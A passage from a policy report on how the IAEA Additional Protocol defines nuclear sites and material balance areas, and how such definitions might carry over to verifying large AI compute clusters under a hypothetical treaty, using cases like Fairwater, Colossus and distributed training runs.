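The test therefore depends mainly on function, with a vague limit on distance. A waste store across the road from a reactor is on the site. A laundry across town that washes the operators' protective clothing arguably provides an essential service too, but would be hard to call co-located.

### What changed in the negotiations

The IAEA Secretariat, the Agency's permanent staff, sent the Board of Governors a full draft of the Protocol in May 1996. On 14 June the Board set up a drafting committee open to all member States, later known as Committee 24. The IAEA recorded 61 States at the committee's first session in July. The committee finished in April 1997, and the Board approved the text on 15 May. According to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, the talks were short largely because they began from the Secretariat's draft.

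A companion volume on the negotiations, by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), reprints the Secretariat's draft. It differs from the adopted text on several points that affect sites:

| Point | Secretariat's draft, 1996 | Adopted text, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the area | The State, "as agreed by the Agency" | The State |
| Closed-down LOFs | Access to the sites of all of them | Only those with hot cells or certain fuel-cycle work |
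| Waste installations | For radioactive waste | For waste of any kind |
| Description of buildings | Description, contents and use | General description with use; contents only if not apparent |
| Notice during an inspection on the site | None | Two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances |
| Grounds for managed access | Safety and commercial secrets | Also physical protection and information useful for making weapons |

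Nearly all the changes favour the State. The exception is the removal of "radioactive" from the waste clause, which widened the definition. This is useful because a State might otherwise describe a tank of chemical waste from reprocessing research as unrelated to radioactivity.

The loss of "as agreed by the Agency" matters most. With those words, the IAEA could have refused a boundary with a suspicious notch. The likely objection is that the IAEA would have gained a say in how many private buildings its inspectors could enter, and that a disagreement could have left a site without a boundary for years. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a broader division in the talks, between States worried about the cost of safeguards to their industries and States that wanted a stronger IAEA. Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain, which all had large civilian nuclear programmes, were among those that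 resisted American efforts to strengthen the draft.

The Secretariat had also offered a physical test for the boundary in an explanatory outline, which Rosenthal and colleagues reprint. Under this test, a site is normally the area inside the external perimeter fence, and the line should follow the security barrier or run close to it, allowing for terrain. The draft article never included this test, and the 2004 guidance on sites does not repeat it.

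A fence is a useful boundary because an analyst can see it in a satellite image and a State cannot move it by editing a form. But a rule based only on fences would include a research centre's biology department if it shared a fence with a reactor, and leave out a waste store across the road. The clause on essential services brings in the waste store. Excluding the biology department requires judgement, which the final text leaves to the State.

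The Secretariat's legal analysis found that existing agreements could already require information about neighbouring buildings in limited cases, depending on the layout of a plant. The Secretariat still put the whole subject in the Protocol, while reserving its existing rights. This was sensible, because inspectors need a clear rule when they are refused access.

### Descriptions, maps and access

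Under Article 2.a.(iii), a State must give a general description of each building on each site, with a map. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force, and updates by 15 May each year. For each building, including temporary ones, the IAEA asks for the number of floors, the floor area, the use, and the main contents if the use does not make them obvious. The map should show the exact boundary, every structure, and the roads, railways and rivers. The IAEA also asks for the coordinates of at least one point if possible, so that analysts can match the map to satellite images.

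A government willing to comply may discover past work in its own laboratories that it did not know about while preparing these declarations. In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that, while preparing its first declarations under the Protocol, it had learned of an undeclared experiment. Scientists at its atomic energy research institute in Daejeon had enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium with lasers in 2000. A government that was knowingly hiding work, as Iraq was before 1991, would presumably have omitted it from its declarations.

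To guard against false declarations, Article 5.a gives the IAEA access to any place on a site. Article 4 lets it visit places selectively to make sure there is no undeclared material or activity. The IAEA is not allowed to inspect the buildings mechanically or systematically, but it can ask to see one without first finding anything wrong.

The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, stating the reasons for the visit and the planned activities. If inspectors are already on the site for an inspection or to verify its design, the IAEA can request access to another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Inspectors may look around, use radiation detectors and take environmental samples, typically by wiping surfaces for dust that may contain traces of uranium or plutonium.

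Managed access, under Article 7, lets the State limit what inspectors see for safety or security, to protect commercial secrets, or to avoid spreading knowledge that would help someone make a nuclear weapon. For example, the State might cover a control panel or keep inspectors to an agreed route. But the arrangements must still let the IAEA obtain credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A State may say in its declaration where it expects to need such limits, which can avoid disputes when inspectors arrive.

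### Drawing the boundary: a research centre and a campus

The IAEA guidelines include sample declarations for an invented country, Ruritania. The declaration for its nuclear research centre lists each of the 22 buildings and four security gates separately. Three of the buildings are the main parts of facilities: a pilot enrichment plant, a fuel fabrication and testing plant, and a research reactor. A fourth contains hot cells belonging to the fuel plant, and a fifth is a radiochemistry laboratory that counts as a location outside facilities (LOF).

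The other 17 buildings, with about 17,000 square metres of floor space, are neither facilities nor LOFs. They include waste treatment plants, workshops, offices, a visitor centre and the cafeteria. The visitor centre is hard to describe as an essential service, but inspectors can ask to see it because Ruritania has drawn the site boundary around all of these buildings. The area delimited by the State here covers more than the clause on essential services would on its own.

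In one building, a company, Rotating Machines, makes centrifuge parts, and a government laboratory, the Advanced Projects Agency, rents about a third of the floor space for research on laser enrichment. The site boundary goes around the whole building, whoever holds the lease. Ruritania notes that parts of the building may need managed access, and it sends the IAEA a new entry when the laboratory expands to half the space. Because the two operators are inside the same boundary, they share one site, with one map and one list of buildings.

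Three more buildings are harder to classify. They once housed research on extracting uranium from poor ore, and Ruritania's first map for the IAEA included them within the site boundary. The research stopped, and private companies bought the buildings for work on bioengineering and solid-state physics. Ruritania now excludes them from the site but shows the old boundary as a dotted line. In an attachment, it explains what happened there and adds that the new owners are willing to meet the IAEA, although their work is highly proprietary.

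The sale alone cannot justify the new boundary, because ownership is not supposed to count. A better justification is that the uranium research has ended and the new owners do nothing for the nuclear centre. But the sample leaves unclear whether they still use any of the centre's services. If the centre's common plant heats their buildings, an inspector could argue that they use its essential services and belong on the site. Ruritania could reply that "essential" means essential to the nuclear work, which is how the guidelines explain it. An occupant with no nuclear business would then be outside the site even if it shared the centre's heating.

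A university with a small research reactor raises the same problem across a whole campus. The IAEA acknowledges that it may be difficult to decide which university buildings to declare, and advises States to judge by their relevance to the nuclear work. Applied to an imaginary campus, its advice would give roughly this result:

- **On the site:** the reactor building, its hot cell and waste store, the workshop next door that makes parts for the reactor, and a neighbouring building where engineers do nuclear research that the State has to declare. The computer centre belongs there too if it is close by and the reactor depends on it.
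- **Off the site, but described separately:** the old chemistry building, where staff worked with uranium decades ago. The description helps inspectors plan, and could help explain old traces in an environmental sample.
- **Off the site:** the library, the law school and the student housing.

This might leave several separate areas on the campus map, which the guidelines allow. A university whose engineers only write software to simulate reactor fuel would have no site, because it has no facility or LOF. Ruritania's sample declarations include such a project only in the list of research activities.

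In the European Union, the European Commission also sees these boundaries. Euratom, the EU's nuclear community, is a party to the safeguards agreement of its non-nuclear-weapon States, and the Commission has its own inspectors and keeps design records for each plant. A 2005 Commission regulation required the States concerned to name a representative for each site, who sent the Commission a description of it. Commission officials may already have visited the plant, so they could notice if a boundary left out an awkward building.

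### If a State draws the line badly

Suppose Ruritania wanted to hide enrichment experiments in its physics building and redrew the boundary to leave the building out. The IAEA would have a good chance of noticing, because the earlier design information shows the old boundary and satellite images show a building in the middle of the centre that is missing from the list. The guidelines, which are not binding, recommend that a State explain any boundary that appears to have been changed to exclude a building.

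The IAEA's options depend on what the building is for. If it were a waste plant, Ruritania would be in breach of Article 18.b, which includes co-located waste installations in the site even if the State's boundary leaves them out. A breach is less clear for a physics building, because Ruritania could say that the physicists do nothing for the reactor. The IAEA has no power to move the site boundary itself.

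The IAEA can still ask the State to clarify any declaration under Article 2.c. Under Article 2.b.(ii), it can also ask about activities at a place outside a site that it considers might be functionally related to the site's activities, and the State must make every reasonable effort to answer. The Secretariat's draft had a similar clause, so the negotiators kept this power when they removed the requirement for the IAEA to agree to the site's boundary.

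The IAEA can still seek access to the building, but only to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and it must normally let the State explain before it asks to go in. It must give at least 24 hours' notice, even if its inspectors are already at the reactor next door. If Ruritania says it is unable to let them in, it need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. A State that draws the boundary to exclude a building therefore deprives inspectors of surprise and of the freedom to choose that building without giving grounds for suspicion.

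In nuclear work, a delay before inspection is often tolerable because uranium leaves traces that environmental sampling can detect even in tiny amounts. Someone can move a centrifuge overnight, but removing every trace from the floor and ventilation ducts is much harder. Requiring inspectors to have grounds for access is a more serious problem, because a competent cheat would try not to give them any. Inspectors faced this difficulty at Tuwaitha, and drawing the site boundary tightly around the reactor would bring part of it back.

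No dispute over a site boundary seems to have become public the way Iran's dispute over Code 3.1 did. This is only weak evidence that States draw honest boundaries, because the IAEA keeps declarations confidential and tries to settle questions in private. Its advice on altered boundaries may reflect experience, since it revised the guidelines after collecting reports of problems from States and its own staff from mid-2002 onwards. Officials had either seen such boundaries or thought them likely enough to plan for.

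The IAEA's best leverage may be its annual conclusion that all nuclear material in a State remained in peaceful activities, rather than Article 18.b. The IAEA can draw this conclusion for a State with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. States value the conclusion, partly because it can lead to fewer routine inspections, and an unexplained gap in a site map gives the IAEA a reason to withhold it.

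## Applying the site definition to AI clusters spread across buildings

An AI treaty could copy the Additional Protocol's rule on sites by substituting a hall of AI chips for the nuclear plant in Article 18.b. A State would then draw a boundary around each hall above some threshold and the nearby installations that provide or use its essential services. At a nuclear research centre, the waste plant and workshops are usually a short walk from the reactor. The largest AI clusters of 2025 and 2026 also have such installations nearby, but some also draw power from another town or split their workloads with chips several states away.

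### The buildings at Mount Pleasant and Memphis

Microsoft's Fairwater campus at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, comes closest to a nuclear site. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes three buildings on 315 acres, totalling 1.2 million square feet, that work as one cluster of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. According to Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, one building contains the AI chips, an air-cooled building beside it contains storage and the ordinary processors that handle training data, and the third cools the water for the chips. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reports that about 550 people worked full-time on the campus when Microsoft finished the first data centre in June 2026, and that a second should open in 2028. Microsoft also received permission in January 2026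 for 15 more data centre buildings there, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, is spread across four properties in and around Memphis, Tennessee, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data centre projects. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 are both in Memphis. The other two, a former warehouse that xAI calls MACROHARDRR and a former power station, are across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Electricity generated at the former power station reaches Colossus 2 over medium-voltage lines. The station is six miles from Colossus 2, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, and xAI bought it when opposition to new gas turbines was growing on the Memphis side.

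Sources count the places at Memphis differently. In the Mississippi Governor's Office's *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026), Musk calls the new Southaven building the company's third data centre in the area. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists three buildings at Colossus 2 alone, the third still under construction. The Governor's release puts the Southaven data centre "in proximity to" one of those in Tennessee, whereas Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025) cites a report that it adjoins Colossus 2. Under a rule like Article 18.b, the difference between nearby and adjoining could determine whether the government sends inspectors one map or two.

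Any map would also have gone out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates, mainly from satellite images and company filings, that Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by 15 June 2026, twice as many as on 6 April. A declaration updated each May, as nuclear declarations are, could have missed half the cluster within a month. The users change as well. SpaceXAI owns the chips, but Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor also use Colossus 2. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all of Colossus 1's capacity (Epoch AI, *Colossus 1*, 2026).

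### One training run in several places

Microsoft's second Fairwater data centre, near Atlanta, began operating in October 2025. MITSMR Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World's First AI Superfactory'* puts it roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) from the first. Dedicated fibre-optic cable connects the two, and Microsoft plans to add more sites. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs, a manager in its cloud business, describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft says the sites are far apart because no single location could supply enough land and power. The announcements don't give the connection's capacity or name a model trained across both sites, so they are better evidence of the network's intended use than of how it has been used so far.

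Distance still matters for much of the work. A signal takes nearly 6 milliseconds to cover 1,100 km of fibre, but less than a microsecond to cross a hall. Microsoft says in *Infinite scale* (2025) that it put the racks on two floors to shorten the cables, and that each Fairwater data centre runs its own single cluster. Developers therefore keep chips that constantly exchange data in the same building, and use the long links for less frequent exchanges.

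Microsoft is not the first company to train this way. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres, according to its December 2023 technical report. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had done the same for GPT-4.5. In September 2025, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, called Google the "master of multi-datacenter-training".

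These companies own or lease very fast connections. Treaty drafters also have to consider developers who don't, because anyone evading the treaty would probably avoid laying a private cable between secret buildings. In ordinary training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different data. After every step, they exchange corrections to keep the copies identical. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, one set of corrections is 140 gigabytes. Sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection would take about three hours, though the step itself may have taken only seconds to compute.

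Developers can get round this by exchanging corrections less often and compressing them. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 machines with eight H100s each, spread over three continents. The machines exchanged results only once every hundred steps and used one byte per number instead of four, which cut the traffic by a factor of 400. The connections carried at most a few gigabits per second, yet the chips were computing 83% of the time, or 96% when all the machines were in the United States. In March 2026 another group published Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, and called its training the largest run of its kind. The group reported about 94% use of the chips over ordinary internet connections with upload speeds of about 110 megabits per second.

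These percentages count only the time lost to waiting. A model may also learn a little less from each operation if its copies drift apart between exchanges. In 2025, Google researchers found that this penalty shrank as models grew, but their largest models had only about 10 billion weights. The INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B runs were also small. The usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one) of training text gives 6 × 10²² FLOP for INTELLECT-1 and about 5 × 10²³ for Covenant-72B. xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, probably took about a thousand times more than Covenant-72B.

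Though small, both of these runs fall in the range that the strict draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor, and the second used almost half the permitted maximum. Each machine in the INTELLECT-1 run had eight H100s, half the number that the draft would allow outside monitored facilities. The connections between machines were well below the 25 gigabits per second at which the draft would treat them as one cluster. The draft also has a test for chips that their owner has connected to work on tasks together, but it might not have applied either, because about 30 independent suppliers provided the machines.

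Scher and Thiergart (2024) anticipated this problem in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They expected large legal runs to stay in a few big data centres and illegal ones to be spread out to avoid notice. They concluded that inspectors should prioritise tracking chips over tracking data centres, partly because many data centres could operate as one.

### Article 18.b applied to three cases

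At Mount Pleasant, the definition gives a sensible result for the buildings already in use. The hall of AI chips is the facility. The cooling plant, electrical equipment and storage building are part of the site because they are near the hall and the chips could not run without them. The site also includes a repair workshop and a store for failed or retired chips, which is the equivalent of a nuclear waste store.

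A literal reading of the site definition could wrongly leave out the second data centre at Mount Pleasant. It is not a facility until chips arrive, and if it has its own cooling and electrical supply, it neither serves the first data centre nor uses its services. The government could therefore leave it off the map until 2028, even though it would be an excellent place to hide chips because it has guards at the gate and builders coming and going every day.

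The definition is more likely to cover too much on an older campus, where AI halls share a substation with halls that run email or store medical records. Those other halls use the same essential service, so the words "or use" make them part of the site, and inspectors could ask to enter any of them. Their operator would object, with some reason, that these halls have nothing to do with the treaty.

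Under Article 18.b, Mount Pleasant and Atlanta would be two sites. A nuclear site may consist of separate pieces of land, but places 1,100 km apart are not co-located. Each site would have an accurate map, but neither map would have to show the cable or indicate that the two clusters work on the same model. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP and inspectors checked each site separately, two campuses that each contributed 6 × 10²³ FLOP to a run would both pass, even though the run exceeded the limit by 20%.

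A broader reading of "co-located" would fix that omission but make sites far too large. Microsoft says the Atlanta campus connects to Wisconsin, older AI supercomputers and the rest of its cloud. The company's cloud has over 400 data centres in 70 regions. If a network connection were enough to make two places one site, a single site would extend over several continents, and inspectors could ask to see a server room in another country because it was on the same network as a cluster in Georgia.

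A leased hall raises different problems. Suppose a developer rents one of four halls in a building in Frankfurt. A bank, a hospital group and a video company rent the other three, and the landlord runs the power supply, the chillers and the room where the network cables enter. The developer's hall is part of the site. The landlord's rooms are too, because ownership doesn't matter under the IAEA's guidance.

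On a natural reading of "or use", the other three tenants are also on the site, since they use the same chillers. This would wrongly expose the hospital group's records. The IAEA's guidance supports the opposite reading, because it explains "essential" as essential to the nuclear work, and the hospital does nothing for the AI cluster. But if the guidance keeps all three halls out, the developer could fill the next hall with chips through a subsidiary presented as a video company. The government would also have to collect the declaration from two businesses, because the developer knows what its chips are and the landlord knows how much power they draw.

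### Four ways to decide what belongs together

These cases are difficult because one definition has to cover several kinds of connection. Places can belong together because they are inside the same fence, have the same operator, share essential services or work on the same computation. The table applies each test separately and does not require the places to be near each other.

| Two places | Same fence | Same operator | Same services | Same computation |
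|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip hall and cooling plant at Mount Pleasant | Together | Together | Together | Apart |
| Mount Pleasant and Atlanta | Apart | Together | Apart, unless the cable counts | Together during a joint run |
| Colossus 2 and its power station | Apart | Together | Together | Apart |
| Leased AI hall and the bank next door | Together | Apart | Together | Apart |

Using **a common fence** to define a site suits a new campus like Mount Pleasant, where one company controls the whole area and analysts can compare the map with a satellite image. In Frankfurt, this test puts the bank and the developer on one site only because they rent halls in the same building. An operator could also manipulate the test cheaply, for example by putting up a fence between two halls at Mount Pleasant and leaving the pipes and cables under it in place.

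**A common operator** is the main element of the site definition for chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, opens part of the civilian chemical industry to inspection. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines a "plant site" as the local integration of one or more plants under one operational control, together with common infrastructure. The treaty doesn't define operational control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), US Commerce Department guidance for American companies, suggests looking for whoever is responsible for budgets, profits, production planning and decisions about the plants. That may be a division within a company, and it need not own the land.

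The chemical definition works better than Article 18.b for two of the AI cases. An operator with one declared plant must include in its site all the other plants it controls in the same locality, even those with no declarable activity. At Mount Pleasant, this rule would probably put the second data centre on the site before any chips arrived, if an unfinished building counted as a plant. In Frankfurt, the definition would exclude the bank, because a tenant with its own management is not under the developer's control. The landlord's chillers would remain on the site, since common infrastructure counts even if someone else operates it.

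The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns companies against dividing themselves into too many plant sites. In its example, a complex with four business groups declares 20 plant sites. The company would find this hard to defend and could face 20 separate inspections instead of four. AI developers would have a similar reason to avoid declaring too many sites if each one could receive its own inspection.

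An inspector applying the chemical test to Colossus 1 could name either SpaceXAI or Anthropic as the operator. SpaceXAI owns the chips, is responsible for keeping the building running and earns the rent. Anthropic has contracted for all the capacity and presumably decides which models to run, which is the closest equivalent to production planning. The choice would matter at Colossus 2, where Anthropic is one of three users. If the user is the operator, that building has three operators, and their shares can change with a contract.

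The chemical rule also has a geographical limit. Under the bureau's guidance, if a plant trucks drums of a chemical to another plant across town, the second plant is not part of the declared site, even if the two have the same owner. Mount Pleasant and Atlanta would also remain separate unless the drafters dropped the word "local", in which case they would have to treat all of Microsoft's AI data centres as one site.

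Defining a site by **a common computation** comes closest to what a limit on training restricts. This definition works best for a run divided between Mount Pleasant and Atlanta, because it would give inspectors one total for the work done at both. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already contains a rule of this type, which tests whether an owner has connected chips to work on tasks together. But the boundary can move whenever an operator assigns a job. Colossus 2 could be three sites one day and part of a larger site the next, with no change that an inspector outside could see.

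It is also hard to say when a computation is common. Microsoft points out that training now includes reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, and the production of synthetic data, which is training material written by other models. A data centre could spend a month generating synthetic data and send the result to the main cluster in one file. Counting that data centre as part of the site would also bring in every other place that contributed a file, but excluding it would let a developer move a large share of the work out of the declared run.

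**Common essential services** are the basis of Article 18.b, and they are the best of the four for finding chips hidden next to a declared cluster. An undeclared hall at Mount Pleasant could take its power and cold water from the declared plant, much as the secret work at Tuwaitha could rely on the centre around it. But the rule would also cover the bank in Frankfurt, which shares only a chiller with the AI cluster, so it needs a limit on whose use of a service counts. The chemical definition supplies a reasonable one, because it starts with the plants one operator controls and then adds the infrastructure that supports them.

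### Power, cooling and the network room

Power and cooling are essential to a cluster because the chips stop without them. At Fairwater, a rack holds 72 chips and draws about 140 kilowatts, and water in a closed loop carries the heat to a shared cooling plant. Anyone adding an undeclared row of racks would have to connect it to that loop. Inspectors could follow the pipes and look for a branch that is not on the plans, but a small air-cooled cluster would have no such branch.

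Outsiders already use cooling and power equipment to estimate what is inside a data centre. In September 2025 Epoch AI saw 121 air-cooled chillers in satellite images of Colossus 2 and calculated that they could support 200 megawatts. This method estimates how many chips a building can run, which is not always how many it contains. Images of Colossus 1 that month showed that some chillers were gone and new cooling towers were going up. Epoch AI lowered its estimate for the building from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents, then restored it in November, when it expected another substation to be supplying the building. Chips equivalent to the missing 67,000 H100s could have been there the whole time, switched off. A treaty concerned with where chips are would therefore still need inspectors to look inside the data hall.

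Operators might accept inspectors in the cooling plant more easily than in the chip hall. Under the CWC, inspectors have unimpeded access to declared plants that work with the more closely controlled chemicals, and more limited access to common infrastructure. AI companies would probably want the reverse, because the chip hall contains the network design and the model's weights, while a chiller or transformer reveals much less about either. Inspectors could begin with the service rooms and ask to enter the hall if the figures there did not match the declared number of chips.

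Readings from these rooms have become harder to interpret, for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Large training jobs make electricity demand rise and fall sharply, which can disturb the grid. At Fairwater, Microsoft smooths the demand with on-site energy storage and software that gives the chips extra work during quiet periods. An electricity meter at the boundary can still measure how much energy the whole campus takes in, but it provides less information about when the chips are training.

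Colossus 2 is six miles from its power station, so it is unclear whether the two are "co-located". The power station provides an essential service by any ordinary standard, but it is in another city, and a literal reader would probably leave it off the site. That would be a loss, because its records would provide an independent check on how much power the cluster uses. The power station would also be a good place to hide chips, since a building beside the turbines could take electricity before it reached the meter at Colossus 2.

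Drafters might include in a cluster's site any installation connected to it by a line or pipe that serves only the cluster, whether or not the installation is nearby. The Southaven power station would then be included to the extent that it supplies Colossus 2. The public power stations that supply Atlanta would be excluded, even though Microsoft relies so heavily on the grid there that its AI chips have no on-site backup generation. If an international border ran between a cluster and its power station, the two States would still have to make separate declarations, because each can draw boundaries only on territory it controls.

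The same test fails for the network room. Following a dedicated power line leads to one more service building, because the line has a source at one end and a user at the other. But a dedicated data cable from Mount Pleasant leads to Atlanta, where another cluster has its own power, cooling and network room, and other cables lead further from there. The network room belongs on the site because the cluster needs it, but the boundary has to stop at the room's wall. Nearness is a vague criterion, but it keeps a site small enough for an inspector to walk around.

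### Declaring sites and the links between them

It would be better to keep ordinary local sites and add a second record for the connections between them. Each site would follow the Chemical Weapons Convention's model of a plant site, covering the buildings in one locality under one operator's control and the infrastructure that supports them. Each large link that leaves a site would have its own entry in the second record. For a data cable, the entry would give the sites at its two ends, its owner, its maximum capacity and the halls it can reach. For a dedicated power line, it would give the power station and the line's capacity.

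The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA the right to ask about places functionally related to a site. An AI treaty could go further and require states to declare such places without being asked. If a cable ran between two countries, both governments would describe it, and inspectors would have reason to ask about any differences.

Microsoft's two campuses would remain two sites with two maps, with one entry recording the cable between them. At Memphis, Colossus 2 and the Southaven data centre would share a site if they adjoin. The power station would be declared separately, as a site or a smaller place, and linked to them by the power line. The declaration would name the companies using each hall, but this would not affect the boundary, so a new contract with Anthropic would change one line of the declaration and not the map.

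A list of cables shows only which clusters could work together, so the treaty would also need a register of training runs, in which developers name every participating site and give the run's total compute. If two campuses each contributed 6 × 10²³ FLOP to a run, the register would show a single run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could compare the register with the list of cables and ask, for example, why a high-capacity link had no joint run registered. The owner might have a good answer, since companies also use such links to move customers' data and store backups.

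Defining a site by its network connections works poorly when the links between buildings are slow. Covenant-72B's developers needed only about 110 megabits per second to send their results, which is less than many homes have. If operators had to declare every connection of that speed, the rule would cover most offices in a modern city, but a threshold high enough to exclude those offices would miss the Covenant-72B training run.

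Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the links, which would do more than recording them. Inspectors would limit the data going in and out of a group of chips (128 in their example) but let chips within the group communicate freely. Answering users' questions in text requires moving very little data in or out of the group, while distributed training normally requires moving a lot. They think this could work with small changes to existing technology and without access to the developer's code, though inspectors would need to visit and watch the equipment.

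Microsoft's figures suggest how tight such a limit could be. It says a Fairwater rack, which has 72 chips, can process 865,000 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, that comes to about 28 megabits per second. At that speed, a single exchange for a model the size of INTELLECT-1, at one byte per weight, would take about 48 minutes, and one for a model with a trillion weights would take more than three days. The limit would slow the largest models most, which would fit the treaty's purpose.

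Better compression or longer gaps between exchanges would weaken the bandwidth limit, and Covenant-72B already used much stronger compression than INTELLECT-1. Inspectors would also have to watch the building's doors, because a courier who carries out a one-terabyte drive once a day moves data at an average of 93 megabits per second, more than three times the limit on the cable.

Such limits can apply only to chips that inspectors know about. The developers of a training run like INTELLECT-1, using eight-chip machines in rented rooms, could leave all of those rooms off their declaration. A list of sites and links would not reveal the omission, so the inspectors' best chance of finding the rooms would be to trace the chips after the factory sold them.

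## Material balance areas and how nuclear material is accounted for

Site declarations help inspectors decide where to look, but inspectors rely on the accounts for each material balance area (MBA) to tell whether any uranium or plutonium is missing. INFCIRC/153, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), makes accountancy the measure "of fundamental importance" and treats seals and cameras as complementary. Under paragraph 30, the technical conclusion of the IAEA's checks is a statement, for each MBA, of the amount of material unaccounted for over a period, with the limits of accuracy.

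### Two conditions for an account

Paragraph 110 defines a material balance area (MBA) as an area in or outside a facility where the quantity of nuclear material in each transfer in or out can be determined. It must also be possible to determine the physical inventory, which is the material actually there, whenever necessary and by specified procedures.

An area can be a material balance area (MBA) if it is possible to determine how much nuclear material enters and leaves it, and how much is inside. Both conditions are necessary because the account compares how much material should be in the area, based on the transfers, with how much is there, based on the inventory. A building doesn't qualify if material can leave through an unmetered pipe or collect in equipment where nobody can measure or estimate it. The conditions don't mention ownership, fences or purpose, so an MBA can be a single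 room or a whole power station.

Operators take the measurements at key measurement points, where the material is in a form they can measure. A power reactor would typically have these points where fresh fuel arrives and spent fuel leaves, and at the fuel store, the core and the spent fuel pond. The term "strategic point" also covers places where inspectors attach a seal or install a camera, such as a hatch that any fuel container must pass through. Under paragraph 116, the strategic points together must yield the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. A poor choice of points would limit both the account and the routine inspectors, who may visit only those points.

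### Where the boundary goes

The IAEA has more say over MBAs than over sites. A State delimits its own sites, but under paragraph 46(b) the IAEA uses the facility's design information to determine the MBAs for its own accounts, and the paragraph lists four criteria for doing so. The results go into the Subsidiary Arrangements, so the State still has a part in the details.

The size of a material balance area should depend on how accurately the operator can close its material balance. Suppose a plant makes fuel from 2,000 kg of plutonium a year with an uncertainty of 0.5%, or 10 kg. A store next door holds 100 kg of plutonium in mixed waste, which the operator can measure only to within 25%, or 25 kg. If the errors are independent, a single account covering both would have an uncertainty of about 27 kg (the square root of 10² + 25²). With separate accounts, the fuel plant's uncertainty stays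 at 10 kg, so the poor measurements in the waste store can't hide a loss at the plant.

The second criterion is to take advantage of containment and surveillance, which means walls, seals and cameras. If a process hall has thick walls and two doors, cameras on the doors help to show that nothing left without being weighed. The fourth criterion lets a State request a special MBA around a process step that involves commercial secrets. Inspectors can then check what enters and leaves the step without studying the equipment. The second condition in paragraph 110 still applies, so the operator needs a way to determine what is inside the equipment, perhaps by emptying it.

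The third criterion allows the IAEA to combine several MBAs into one for its own accounts, even if they are at "distinct sites", when this is consistent with its verification requirements. The clearest example is the catch-all MBA, which covers many locations outside facilities (LOFs) in one State. If thirty hospitals, universities and factories in a country each use a little uranium, the IAEA can keep one account for all of them, often treating each LOF as a key measurement point.

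A catch-all MBA saves a lot of paperwork but gives less detail about where material is. If a hospital gives its uranium to a university in the same catch-all area, the area's total doesn't change, so the account would balance even if the IAEA's record of the uranium's location were out of date. This is acceptable for small amounts, and inspectors can still compare the list of items with what they find at each address.

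The catch-all material balance area shows that one account can cover material in several separate places. A site has to be small enough for inspectors to walk around, but an account only requires that transfers can be measured and that someone can check the stock. An AI agreement could likewise put the chips in fifty small offices into one account without treating the offices as a single site.

### Counting fuel elements and weighing powder

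At the end of each period, usually a year, the operator takes a physical inventory and compares it with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything added since, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there.

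In an item MBA, the material stays in units that people can identify and count. Suppose a research reactor starts the year with 60 fuel elements, receives 12 and ships 8. The book inventory is 60 + 12 − 8 = 64. If the operator counts 64, the MUF is zero. If the operator counts 63, measurement error cannot explain the missing element. The books may contain a mistake, but the IAEA treats any nonzero MUF in an item MBA as a problem to investigate.

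An operator could replace real elements with dummies without changing the count, so inspectors also test some of the elements with radiation detectors. If one of the 64 elements is a dummy and inspectors test 16 at random, they have a 25% chance of picking it. With four dummies, the chance that they pick at least one rises to 69%. A State therefore runs a greater risk of detection if it needs several elements to obtain enough material for a weapon than if it needs only one.

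In a bulk MBA, workers handle the material as powder, liquid or gas. Some of it sticks to filters and pipes, and every scale has a small error. Suppose a plant making reactor fuel begins the year with 20,000 kg of uranium, receives 100,000 kg, ships 98,000 kg and measures 21,800 kg in stock at the end. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is (20,000 + 100,000 − 98,000) − 21,800 = 200 kg. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.3% for this type of plant, which is 300 kg if applied to the year's receipts, so a difference of 200 kg is unremarkable. The next year's MUF might be negative, an apparent gain of uranium. A MUF of exactly zero would be unusual enough to make an inspector wonder whether someone had adjusted the books.

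The IAEA can also check accounts against each other, because a shipment from one MBA should appear as a receipt in another. An operator who invented a shipment to cover a theft would need a false receipt at the other end. The IAEA matches shipments with receipts within and between States, and sends governments the results twice a year. If the sender records 100 kg in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, both figures go into the records and the 5 kg is a shipper/receiver difference.

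### An error of ten significant quantities

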